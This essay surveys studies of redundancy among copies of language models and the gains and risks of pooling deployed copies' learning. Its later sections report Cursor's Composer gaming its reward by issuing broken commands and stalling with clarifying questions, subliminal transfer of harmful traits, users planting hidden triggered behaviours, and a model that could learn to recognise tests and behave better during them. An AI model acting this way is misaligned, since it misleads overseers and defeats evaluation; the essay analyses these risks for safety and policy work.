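The correlations in the table are the lowest and highest that *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) reports for groups of people (0.02 and 0.35) and for debating language models (0.56 and 0.85). In the main experiment, groups of up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered a question alone, then revised their answers twice after reading everyone else's. Bertalanič and Fortuna counted the distinct answers each group ended with, giving less weight to rare ones, and fitted the formula to the counts. The correlation was 0.85 on MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions, and 0.56 on GSM-Hard, a set of word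 problems with numerical answers. By this measure, a group of any size is worth at most about 1.2 independent copies on the exam questions and 1.8 on the word problems.

These figures measure how much the copies' answers overlap, including correct answers, so they don't show exactly how much the copies' errors overlap. Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured whether copies tended to be right on the same questions. After a debate, that correlation was even higher, at 0.91 or 0.92 on all three tests. But part of it comes from the questions themselves, since nearly every copy gets an easy one right.

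The comparison with people is even looser. The human figures come from older experiments in which people pulled a rope, shouted or mapped a crisis together, and they reflect how much less each person achieved as the group grew. Someone who pulls less hard in a group lowers its output, but not by repeating other people's mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna call the resemblance a structural analogy. The figures don't show that a team of people makes more independent judgements than a team of models.

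### Similarity before and after contact

The same experiment can separate the two causes of redundancy because the copies answered once before they saw one another's work. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, their agreement on the exam questions was about 0.97 before the debate and 0.94 after it, so contact could hardly have made them more alike.

On the word problems, agreement rose from 0.51 to 0.78. In a control condition, each copy reread only its own earlier answer, presented as a colleague's, and agreement fell to 0.42. Contact between copies therefore explains a good part of the redundancy on the word problems, whereas nearly all of it on the exam questions comes from identical weights.

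Thirty copies that reread only their own work ended with an average of 6.1 distinct answers to a word problem, compared with 1.8 for copies that debated. The extra variety did little for accuracy because many of the additional answers were wrong. A majority vote solved 28% of the problems without debate and 26% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. But debate made it much more common for all 30 copies to agree on the same wrong answer, which happened in 26% of problems after a debate and 3% when the copies worked alone. If the copies then trained on these shared answers, none of them would have the right one to pass on.

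Stronger models were more alike. With the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the fitted correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.77 on the word problems and from 0.85 to 0.96 on the exam questions. Some of this increase must be harmless, because models that are right more often also agree more often.

Mixing models from different families helped a little. When 30 debaters were split equally among Qwen, Llama and Ministral models, the number of distinct answers rose from 1.79 to 2.25 on the word problems and from 1.12 to 1.34 on the exam questions. Bertalanič and Fortuna's fitted curves have higher ceilings, including 2.85 on the word problems, but groups of 30 were well short of that figure.

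### Adding different agents instead of identical ones

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the two ways of enlarging a group, using three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, seven tests of reasoning and knowledge, and groups of 2 to 16 agents. Some agents also received a persona, an instruction to behave like, for example, an expert mathematician or a careful logician. The table gives the results when agents answered independently and then voted.

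| Agents in the group | Number needed to match 16 identical agents | Best accuracy at any group size |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 16 | 65.5% |
| One model, different personas | 8 | 66.0% |
| Different models | 4 | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 76.9% |

The finding that two different agents match 16 identical ones is less impressive than it sounds. When two voters disagree, the vote is tied, and if chance decides ties, a pair is right exactly as often as its members are on average. Voting therefore doesn't help two agents, however different they are. The pair probably did well because its members were individually better than the agents in the comparison group, whose score was averaged over all three models, including the weakest.

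The best accuracy in larger groups is better evidence for diversity, because the majority in a larger group can outvote one agent's mistake. Even so, 16 copies of the strongest model would have been a fairer baseline than an average of all three models. Personas alone added only half a point, which suggests that telling copies to think differently helps much less than using different models.

Diversity delayed the diminishing returns but did not remove them. In a further test using all three models, groups with varied personas scored 72.5% with two agents, 79.6% with eight and 81.1% with 16. Yang and colleagues estimate that groups of identical agents stop improving at about four agents, and groups of different agents at about eight. They also warn against adding variety indiscriminately. For instance, making each model's choice of words more random may produce more varied errors. Patel similarly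 complained to Sutskever that this only produces gibberish.

Both studies measured how well agents answer together, not how well they learn. No weights changed, and the agents carried nothing over between questions. A thousand copies working as consultants might all have given the same answer to a question on their first day, but they meet different clients and can bring back different lessons. The ceiling of 1.8 copies therefore doesn't apply to what they learn. It is more relevant when copies choose what to try, because copies with the same habits may all choose the same thing.

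### March's model of a group that agrees too early

Contact can also remove differences between learners before the group has benefited from them. The organisation theorist James March described how this happens in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). In his model, the members of an organisation learn from a shared body of knowledge, and their beliefs in turn change it.

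In *A Computational Study Explaining Processes Underlying Phase Transition*, Chanda and McKelvey (2018) reran the model with 50 members and 30 facts about the world, each either +1 or −1. A member's initial belief about each fact is equally likely to be right, wrong or missing. The shared knowledge, called the code, starts empty. Each period then has two steps.

- Each member compares its beliefs with the code. Wherever the code has a value and the member's belief differs, the member adopts the code's value with probability p₁.
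- The code learns from the members who know more facts than it does. If those who favour one value outnumber those who favour the other by K, the code adopts the majority's value with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᴷ.

Chanda and McKelvey set p₂ to 0.5, so the code follows the majority 50% of the time when its margin is one member and 88% of the time when its margin is three. Learning stops when the code and all the members hold the same beliefs. The table shows the share of facts the code has right at that point.

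| Members | Average p₁ of 0.2 | Average p₁ of 0.5 | Average p₁ of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All learn at the same rate | 80.0% | 73.1% | 69.8% |
| Slow and fast learners mixed | 81.7% | 78.6% | 72.7% |
| Mixed, with more wrong beliefs than right ones at the start | 17.3% | 21.9% | 34.9% |

In the first row of results, the faster the members learn, the less they all know in the end. Between them, the 50 members almost certainly begin with the right belief about every fact, since the chance that none of them has it for a given fact is (2/3)⁵⁰, or less than one in 600 million. But they lose some of those beliefs before the code includes them. Suppose the code is wrong about a fact and one member is right. The probability that this member still has its own belief after five periods is 33% if p₁ is 0.2 and 0.03% if p₁ is 0.8.

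The delay is useful because the code comes to learn from better-informed members. After its first update, it has about 40% of the facts right and 40% wrong. From then on, it learns only from members who have more facts right than it does, and after the next update it has 60% right and 32% wrong. An unpopular belief that survives long enough may be the majority view among these better-informed members.

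Mixing fast and slow learners works better than having everyone learn at the same moderate rate. In the mixed groups, slow learners have a p₁ of 0.1 and fast ones 0.9. The fast learners soon know more than the code about some facts, while the slow ones keep beliefs that the code has not yet absorbed. At an average rate of 0.5, the mixed group ends up with about 24 of the 30 facts and the uniform group with 22.

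Sharing is still worthwhile in these groups, because a member starts with only a third of the facts and ends with at least 70%. In the last row, however, Chanda and McKelvey made 15% of each member's beliefs wrong, so that members began with 28% of the facts right and 43% wrong. After its first update, the code was wrong about 84% of the facts. When most members learned slowly, the group finished with 17% right, worse than if nobody had shared. Fast learning did less damage because it ended the decline sooner.

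These results reverse the usual advice for topics on which most of the group is mistaken. Copies of one model are particularly likely to be mistaken together because they tend to have the same misconceptions. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, Bertalanič and Fortuna's 30 debaters unanimously chose a wrong answer to 48% of the questions.

The members in March's model never observe the world after the start, so once they agree, they gain nothing from further exchange. Agents that keep working would continue to bring in new information, but they can still stop looking for alternatives, as Jha and colleagues' agents did when all their skill files descended from one early revision.

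### How the network affects a search

In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), David Lazer and Allan Friedman asked how a group's pattern of contacts affects this trade-off. Their simulated agents searched for solutions to problems with many local peaks, which are solutions that no small change can improve even though better ones exist. In a densely connected network, a good solution reaches everybody quickly and average performance soon rises, but everybody may then settle on the same local peak. A sparser network spreads discoveries more slowly, so some agents keep exploring other areas and the group can finish with a better solution.

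Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested this prediction on people in 2012 and found the opposite. Sixteen players searched a map for the highest payoff over 15 rounds, each seeing the choices and payoffs of three neighbours. Groups did better in networks with shorter paths between players, even on maps with many peaks. Mason and Watts attributed this to people copying one another only partly and inaccurately, which kept the group varied even though information spread fast.

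He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, gave the same game to groups of 16 copies of GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers used 60 new maps and the original eight networks, in which the average distance between two players ranges from 2.2 to 3.9 steps. Each map was a grid of 101 by 101 squares with payoffs of up to 100.

In 7,677 of 7,680 cases, a copy's first choice was the square at the centre of the map, so 16 copies learned only what one could have found out. The researchers then added one sentence to the instructions for the first round, telling each copy to choose a square at random. This raised the average payoff over the game by 9.4 points. With the added sentence, groups found the top of the highest peak in 62 to 76% of games, depending on the difficulty of the map, compared with 25 to 54% without it.

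The network mattered much less, and had no clear effect without the sentence. With the sentence, groups in networks with shorter paths earned more, but the best and worst networks differed by less than three points, and this difference had disappeared by the last round. Faster contact helped early on, as Lazer and Friedman predicted, but it didn't lower the final result, even on maps with many peaks. The test provides little evidence about denser or sparser contact, because every agent had exactly three neighbours in all eight networks.

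The models copied more than people did. After the first round, agents with random starts chose a square close to a neighbour's previous choice 86% of the time, compared with 54% for people. By the end, the agents were two or three squares apart on average, while people were about ten apart. The correlation between copying and earnings was also weaker for agents with random starts (0.42) than for people (0.69). He and colleagues suspect that the models often moved towards a neighbour regardless of how well that neighbour was doing.

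Becoming alike was not itself a problem. The researchers also ran two standard search algorithms, which estimate each square's payoff from what they and their neighbours have seen. The algorithms copied about 75% of the time and ended up as close together as the language models, but they found the highest peak in 91 to 99% of games. They searched more effectively before converging, and converging is the right outcome once one of them has found the best square.

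### Open-ended tasks and tasks with clear rules

Agents writing a plan or an essay have no known best answer to compare their work with, so it is harder for them to tell whether they have converged on something good. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) reports that when different models read one another's work on such tasks, they immediately reached a consensus, which erased the variety that was the reason for using different models. The first round of contact made solutions worse 57% of the time.

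Results were very different on Knapsack, a puzzle about packing the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. Criticism from other agents raised the success rate from zero to between 47 and 73%. The puzzle's rules probably explain the difference, because an agent told that its items are too heavy can add up the weights and check. An agent told that its essay should take another direction has nothing to check, so it can only accept the comment or ignore it.

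The effect on ordinary test questions lies between these extremes. In Yang and colleagues' tests of mixed models with varied personas, groups that discussed their answers for four rounds scored three to five percentage points lower than groups that only voted. In their comparison of the four kinds of group, however, the best results with discussion and with voting were within a point of each other. Bertalanič and Fortuna's debaters corrected their mistakes far more often than they abandoned right answers, but so did copies that reconsidered their own work without debating, and those copies used a small fraction of the tokens. The apparent benefit of debate in that experiment came from taking a second look.

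*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examined a more open-ended task, in which groups of agents running DeepSeek-V3 discussed a research topic and wrote one proposal. For each condition, the researchers ran 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics. They measured the variety of the proposals with the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct ideas from how similar the texts are. Human experts who compared pairs of collections of proposals agreed with the score 87% of the time about which was more varied.

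As the groups grew from three agents to seven, the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total score rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. But each discussion produced a single proposal however many agents took part, so there was little reason to expect variety to grow in proportion to group size.

The way agents related to one another made a larger difference. Groups of agents playing early-career researchers with no leader had a Vendi score of 8.08, while groups playing experts from different fields had a score of 4.65. The expert groups' proposals averaged 8.50 out of ten for quality, compared with 7.88 for the early-career groups, although the judge was also DeepSeek-V3. Varied proposals are more useful than slightly better but similar ones if somebody can test several and keep the best, but variety matters less to a user who will read only one.

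### Working alone first and limiting contact

Several of these studies also tested ways to preserve variety. *The Interaction Tax* reports that letting agents work out their own solutions before they interact reduces the loss. Chen and colleagues used a procedure from research on human groups, in which everyone writes down ideas before seeing anyone else's. Discussions that began this way had the greatest initial variety.

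Chen and colleagues also divided agents into subgroups. Variety recovered midway through the discussion, and agents kept criticising one another's ideas for longer than in undivided groups. With OpenAI's o1-mini, however, the version with subgroups produced less variety than the one without. The two also used different personas, so the subgroups may not have been the cause. These remedies preserved variety, but the researchers measured quality only with an automatic judge, and they don't claim that the best proposals improved much.

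A developer could also have each agent read fewer peers or hold fewer rounds of discussion. Bertalanič and Fortuna argue that the two are interchangeable. In their model, an agent who disagrees with the majority switches with probability α each time it reads a majority answer. If it reads *k* peers in each of τ rounds, the group's agreement rises from r₀ to about

1 − (1 − r₀)(1 − α)^(kτ)

so only the product kτ matters. They tested this with groups of ten copies on the word problems. When the product was four, agreement was between 0.51 and 0.56, whether a copy read one peer in each of four rounds, two peers in each of two, or four peers at once. When the product was 12, agreement was between 0.66 and 0.69. On the exam questions, agreement varied more than this when the product was two or four, and less when it was six or more.

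According to this formula, reducing contact only postpones agreement, because the agents do nothing new between rounds. Pauses are more useful if the agents spend them exploring. Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and Lazer reported in 2018 that groups with intermittent contact can outperform groups in constant contact, because the breaks restore independent exploration. Jha and colleagues' agents likewise did better when they spread out their four observations of peers. The amount an agent takes from others also matters. Amico and colleagues' copies did worse when six of their eight items came from others than when four did.

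Sutskever suggested in his interview with Patel that contact could even make agents more different if they had a reason to avoid one another's approaches. An agent competing with others on the same problem may see that many of them are using one approach, decide it isn't worth pursuing, and choose another. If agents earn the same reward for copying a solution as for finding a new one, they have no reason to avoid one another's approaches.

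Keeping learners apart can preserve only the variety they started with. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 kept producing ideas from the same narrow range under every persona and discussion format they tried. In the study by He and colleagues, 16 copies made their first choice without seeing the others' choices, and nearly all of them went to the centre of the map. They spread out only when the instructions told them to choose at random.

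## What a developer gains and risks by pooling

When a company feeds what its deployed copies learn back into one model, each additional copy discovers less than the one before. But all the copies get every lesson that reaches the model at once, so a lesson gets used more often when there are more copies. The same is true of anything harmful the model picks up.

### One lesson for every copy

Suppose a situation comes up once in 100,000 encounters and each copy has 200 encounters a month. A single copy would meet it about once in 42 years, so nobody would pay to train that copy for it. A million copies would together meet it about 2,000 times a month, and one copy's experience can prepare all the others.

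The table applies this to the long-tailed job in the consultants example, where unfamiliar situations make up about 0.69/√N of the work after *N* pooled encounters. Each copy contributes 200 encounters to the pool and then handles another 1,000.

| Copies | Unfamiliar encounters per copy, out of 1,000 | Familiar encounters handled by all copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 951 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 99,500 |
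| 1,000 | 1.5 | 998,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 9,995,000 |

The value of each copy levels off as copies are added, because at most all 1,000 of its encounters can be familiar. Total value keeps growing almost in proportion to the number of copies, but most of that growth comes from extra work and very little from extra learning. The 101st copy's lessons save the other 100 copies a total of about 2.4 unfamiliar encounters. The 10,001st copy's lessons save the other 10,000 a total of only 0.24, even though a hundred times as many copies use them.

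Reuse can't make up for the decline because the copies need the latest lessons least often. In this job, a situation that first appears at the *N*-th encounter has an average probability of 1/(2*N*), so the copies will need its lesson only 0.5 times, on average, in the next *N* encounters. At the start, the group learned the lessons that every copy uses daily.

Cursor runs a loop of this kind for Composer, its programming model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the result and releases it. When Cursor compared versions on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3%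 faster. Cursor had earlier trained its Tab model in a similar way. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Users' reactions are noisy, so each update needs a lot of data. This means a company with more users can update more often. Jackson and colleagues don't report how the size of the gains depends on the number of users, information needed to forecast market leadership.

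### Whether the leader pulls away

In August 2026, Patel predicted in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that the returns to being ahead would accelerate once deployment became part of training. The company with the best model would attract more users with harder work, and their feedback would improve the model further. Holding a model back would then mean losing that feedback. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June, and Patel points out that a competitor with a weaker model could use such a gap to learn from real users.

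He also expects accumulated learning to make it harder for customers to change supplier. At present a programmer can start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code. Once a model has learned how an organisation works, changing supplier would be like dismissing an employee with months of experience and training a replacement, so suppliers could charge more. Customers would foresee this, but many might accept it to get a model that improves with use. Patel thinks AI companies may subsidise customers who let the model train on their sessions, and deny their best models to those who refuse.

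Personalised models would cost large customers less per request. A set of weights runs efficiently only when it serves many requests at once, more than 2,400 by Patel's estimate for the open model DeepSeek V3. A large company could have enough requests to run its own version efficiently. An individual with a private version might use over 100 times as much computation per request, so small customers would probably have to share a pooled model or settle for adapters.

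Patel had been more sceptical eight months earlier. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expected some company to make early progress on continual learning and competitors to work out its method by using the product. Earlier feedback advantages, such as having more chat users, had done little to reduce competition, and the three leading companies still changed places every month or so. He guessed that staff moving between companies, rumours or reverse engineering had cancelled out each lead.

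These views conflict less than they seem to. Competitors can copy a method by studying a product, but they can't copy the records of a million work sessions that way. But the records are subject to diminishing returns, and the August essay doesn't explain why the leader's extra sessions would be an exception.

In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever predicted that after one company made an advance, others would produce something similar and push prices down, and competition would then lead companies to specialise. One might become very good at litigation and another at some other complicated kind of work. Patel objected that a model that learns as people do could learn any job. Sutskever agreed, but said a rival would already have used a huge amount of computing and experience to learn its speciality, and nobody else would want to start from the beginning.

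Patel replied that this required several companies to have such a learner at the same time, and that a company that had one first could set copies of it to learn every job in the economy. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said his strong intuition was that events would go differently. He did not explain how, so their disagreement is about how much of an advantage a head start gives.

### What a tenfold lead buys

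Suppose the leader has pooled one million encounters in the long-tailed job and a rival has pooled 100,000. Unfamiliar situations make up 0.07% of the leader's work and 0.22% of the rival's, so having ten times as much experience makes a difference in about one encounter in 670. If both companies collect ten times as much again, the gap shrinks from 0.15 percentage points to 0.05. The leader still fails about a third as often as the rival, but the returns to leading would accelerate only if customers cared increasingly about ever smaller differences.

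A small gap could still decide a market in several ways.

- Long projects multiply it. If a project consists of 500 encounters and a single unfamiliar one ruins it, the leader completes about 70% of projects and the rival about 33%.
- Mistakes may be very expensive. If each unfamiliar encounter costs the customer $1,000, the leader's advantage is worth about $1.50 per encounter, which matters a lot for a service that costs $2 and very little for one that costs $200.
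- Customers or insurers may set a minimum standard. If they insist on fewer than one unfamiliar encounter in 1,000, the leader qualifies and the rival does not. A company that can't sell until it qualifies may never get the experience it needs.

The minimum standard is the best support for Patel's August prediction, because it could stop the rival from learning at all. But such a lead would not last if the job changed quickly. If lessons expire after a month, only lessons from current customers are useful, and a company that lost its customers in spring would have no advantage by summer.

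The model supports Patel's comparison with an experienced employee more than his claim of an accelerating lead. In the earlier example of private knowledge, 2.7% of a copy's work still involved unfamiliar situations peculiar to one employer after 200 encounters. A new supplier's copy would start at 30%, a gap of about 27 points, which is far larger than 0.15 points. But a copy that could learn from single encounters would close most of that gap quickly, because its first 200 encounters would include only about ten different private situations. Customers would be tied to their supplier mainly if copies learned slowly.

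They could also keep recordings of the work. Any model can train on these, so a customer with the right to its own recordings could give them to a new supplier. That right may affect competition as much as the learning method does.

Sutskever's argument also depends on slow learning. A company entering a rival's speciality needs about 480,000 encounters to meet the one-in-1,000 standard, but those encounters contain only about 950 different lessons. A learner as quick as a person could absorb those with little effort. The difficulty would be finding customers willing to put up with it while it learned, and a company that already served the whole economy might find them easily.

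### Traits that spread through unrelated data

Pooling can also pass on traits that nobody meant to teach. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning", in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it. They gave a teacher model a preference, for example by instructing it to love owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the preference and trained a student model on the rest. The student then showed the preference too. They found the same effect with code and written reasoning, and for harmful tendencies. Gizmodo's *Studies Show AI Models Love to Share With One Another* mentions a model that regularly called for the end of humanity.

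Their theoretical explanation relies on a shared starting point. Suppose the student has the weights W and the teacher has W + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave it the trait. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change in proportion to JᵀJΔ. Multiplying this by Δ shows how far the step goes in the teacher's direction:

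Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher along Δ, whatever the inputs are about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. Copies of one model share their starting weights, so pooling among them favours subliminal learning.

Tests between unrelated models have mostly supported this account. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trained Qwen models on numbers from OLMo teachers and vice versa, and found no transfer of a preference for cats, dogs or tigers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer without a shared base, but it was far weaker than with one. Using Pythia, a family of small open models, they counted the students that gave the teacher's favourite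 animal a higher probability than any student of an unbiased teacher did. With the same base, 97% of students passed this threshold, and the median rise in probability among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% passed, with a median rise of 0.8 points.

Patel's candidate for getting work experience into a model's weights is a form of on-policy distillation. The shared base mattered much less in Tang and colleagues' tests of on-policy distillation, where students with the teacher's base had no consistent advantage. A few hundred different texts, used repeatedly, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. Patel's method might therefore pass on unwanted traits even from a small amount of experience.

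Later work has confirmed the effect and shown how uneven it is. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, extended the number experiment to preferences for politicians. One Qwen student answered "Donald Trump" about 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on an ordinary model's numbers. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals, and a Ministral model acquired almost nothing from any teacher. Inspecting the data would not have helped much, because a simple classifier could barely distinguish the numbers of a teacher that favored pandas from those of ordinary models.

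Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it peaked at particular adapter sizes and vanished when training changed all the weights. It also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the standing instruction used in training, but in only 13% without it, close to the untrained model's 9%. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, answers that the adapter results arose because the earlier study used one learning rate for every size. With tuned learning rates and up to a million examples, the trait passed to adapters of every size and to models with all their weights trained. Variety mattered more than repetition, since large adapters learned less from 40 passes through 10,000 examples than from two passes through 25,800. If this holds for pooled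 experience, a growing pool could pass on traits more reliably as its useful lessons become rare.

Testing for one suspected trait may not be enough. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), the students' preference for related cities, animals or colours also rose, sometimes by more than their preference for the teacher's favourite. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* reports that nobody can yet reliably predict which traits will transfer, and that an effective countermeasure works only if the developer knows the trait.

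All these experiments used a single teacher with an implanted preference. A central model that learned from 1,000 copies would acquire only a diluted form of a trait that one of them had. A trait that most of the copies have picked up is a greater danger because pooling preserves what they share.

### Harmful lessons from users

Users can also change the model on purpose. Patel asks how a developer that combines learning from many users would stop some of them from planting a malicious inclination, or a hidden behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances. A user who talks one copy of a frozen model into misbehaving affects one session, but pooling could spread the misbehaviour to every customer, just as it spreads useful lessons.

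A model can learn harmful lessons without an attacker. Composer learned two bad habits from the way Cursor scored it. Cursor had discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor corrected the scoring in both cases. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch in real use than in simulation, because people who need working code will complain.

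That protection is weaker when users like the change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a programming assistant that refuses to help with a possible cyberattack. Some users object that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. A model that learns from user satisfaction would gradually refuse less, without anyone attacking it. Its learned tendency to refuse is stored, unprotected, in the same weights that deployment keeps changing.

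### Inspecting a model that keeps changing

Many proposed AI rules assume that a developer finishes training a model, has it checked and then releases it. Patel argues that the moment of release will stop being meaningful once the base model changes every day in response to millions of sessions. If governments want safety evaluations, he suggests they inspect developers monthly or quarterly. He also thinks it is unwise to settle on a system of regulation now, before anyone knows what the technology will look like.

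*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes an insurance agent whose use of a specialised model unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change, but the developer knows far more about preventing it, and a third company adapted the model for insurers. Wilf-Townsend doubts that rules for companies would solve this, because important changes would happen after the developer released the model. Pooling avoids part of this difficulty if all customers use one central model, because the developer then decides which lessons enter it and can be held responsible for that decision.

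The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* favours earlier intervention. It accepts that testing before release is important but says it has several shortcomings, and calls for policymakers to explore rules that apply even before development begins. Supporters of early checks can also object that periodic inspections find a harmful lesson only after customers have been exposed to it. With quarterly inspections and an update every five hours, there would be about 440 updates between inspections, and a harmful lesson that arrived at a random time would stay in use for an average of six weeks before the next inspection.

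A developer that updates its model frequently can still check each version before releasing it. Cursor, for example, runs automatic tests on every new version of Composer and deploys it only if nothing has become significantly worse. But five hours is too short for experts to probe whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. A developer could run quick tests on every update and inspect the model thoroughly at longer intervals.

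Comparing each version only with the one before it would miss slow changes. If every update made the model refuse 0.1 percentage points fewer dangerous requests, no single comparison would be likely to detect the change, but the refusal rate would fall by 44 points in a quarter. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative therefore suggests limits on how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators examined, with a new evaluation whenever it exceeds them. Under constant testing, however, a model that learns from every session could learn to recognise tests and behave better during them. Keeping test sessions out of the pool would reduce that risk.

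### Whether to pool less

If the gains from pooling shrink and the risk of each exchange does not, there should be a point at which a developer ought to stop. In the long-tailed job, one more pooled encounter lowers the share of unfamiliar situations by about 0.35/N^1.5. Let *q* be the probability that an encounter adds a harmful lesson the developer fails to catch, and *h* the share of later encounters that such a lesson spoils. If a spoiled encounter costs as much as an unfamiliar one, gain and risk are equal when

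0.35/N^1.5 = q × h

The number of copies doesn't appear in this equation because every copy receives the harmful lessons as well as the useful ones. Having more customers increases both the potential gains and the potential harms of pooling, but doesn't change the stopping point.

Suppose one encounter in a million adds a harmful lesson, and each such lesson spoils one encounter in 1,000. The developer should stop pooling at about 500,000 encounters. If better checks let through a tenth as many harmful lessons, the limit rises to about 2.3 million. If instead each harmful lesson does ten times as much damage, the limit falls to about 110,000. These rates are invented, but the example shows that a developer can benefit more from better checks than from more experience.

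Ending pooling altogether would be a poor choice in a job that changes, because the copies would soon have outdated lessons. Pooling selectively is more promising. After a million encounters, the next 100,000 contain only about 67 new situations. A developer that could recognise them could discard everything else and have people read all 67. A planted lesson would probably look new too, but reviewers would have only about 67 items to check for it instead of 100,000.

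The developer could also wait until two copies, working for different customers, had reported the same lesson before sharing it. In the long-tailed job, this raises the share of unfamiliar situations by half, so the copies need 2.25 times as many encounters to bring that share back down. The rule would stop a dishonest user with one account, but not one with many. It would also do little against mistakes that different copies tend to make alike.

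A developer could keep doubtful lessons in written form for a while, since the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. The latest lessons are rarely needed, so copies would seldom have to use tokens to read them, provided they could find the right one when it applied.
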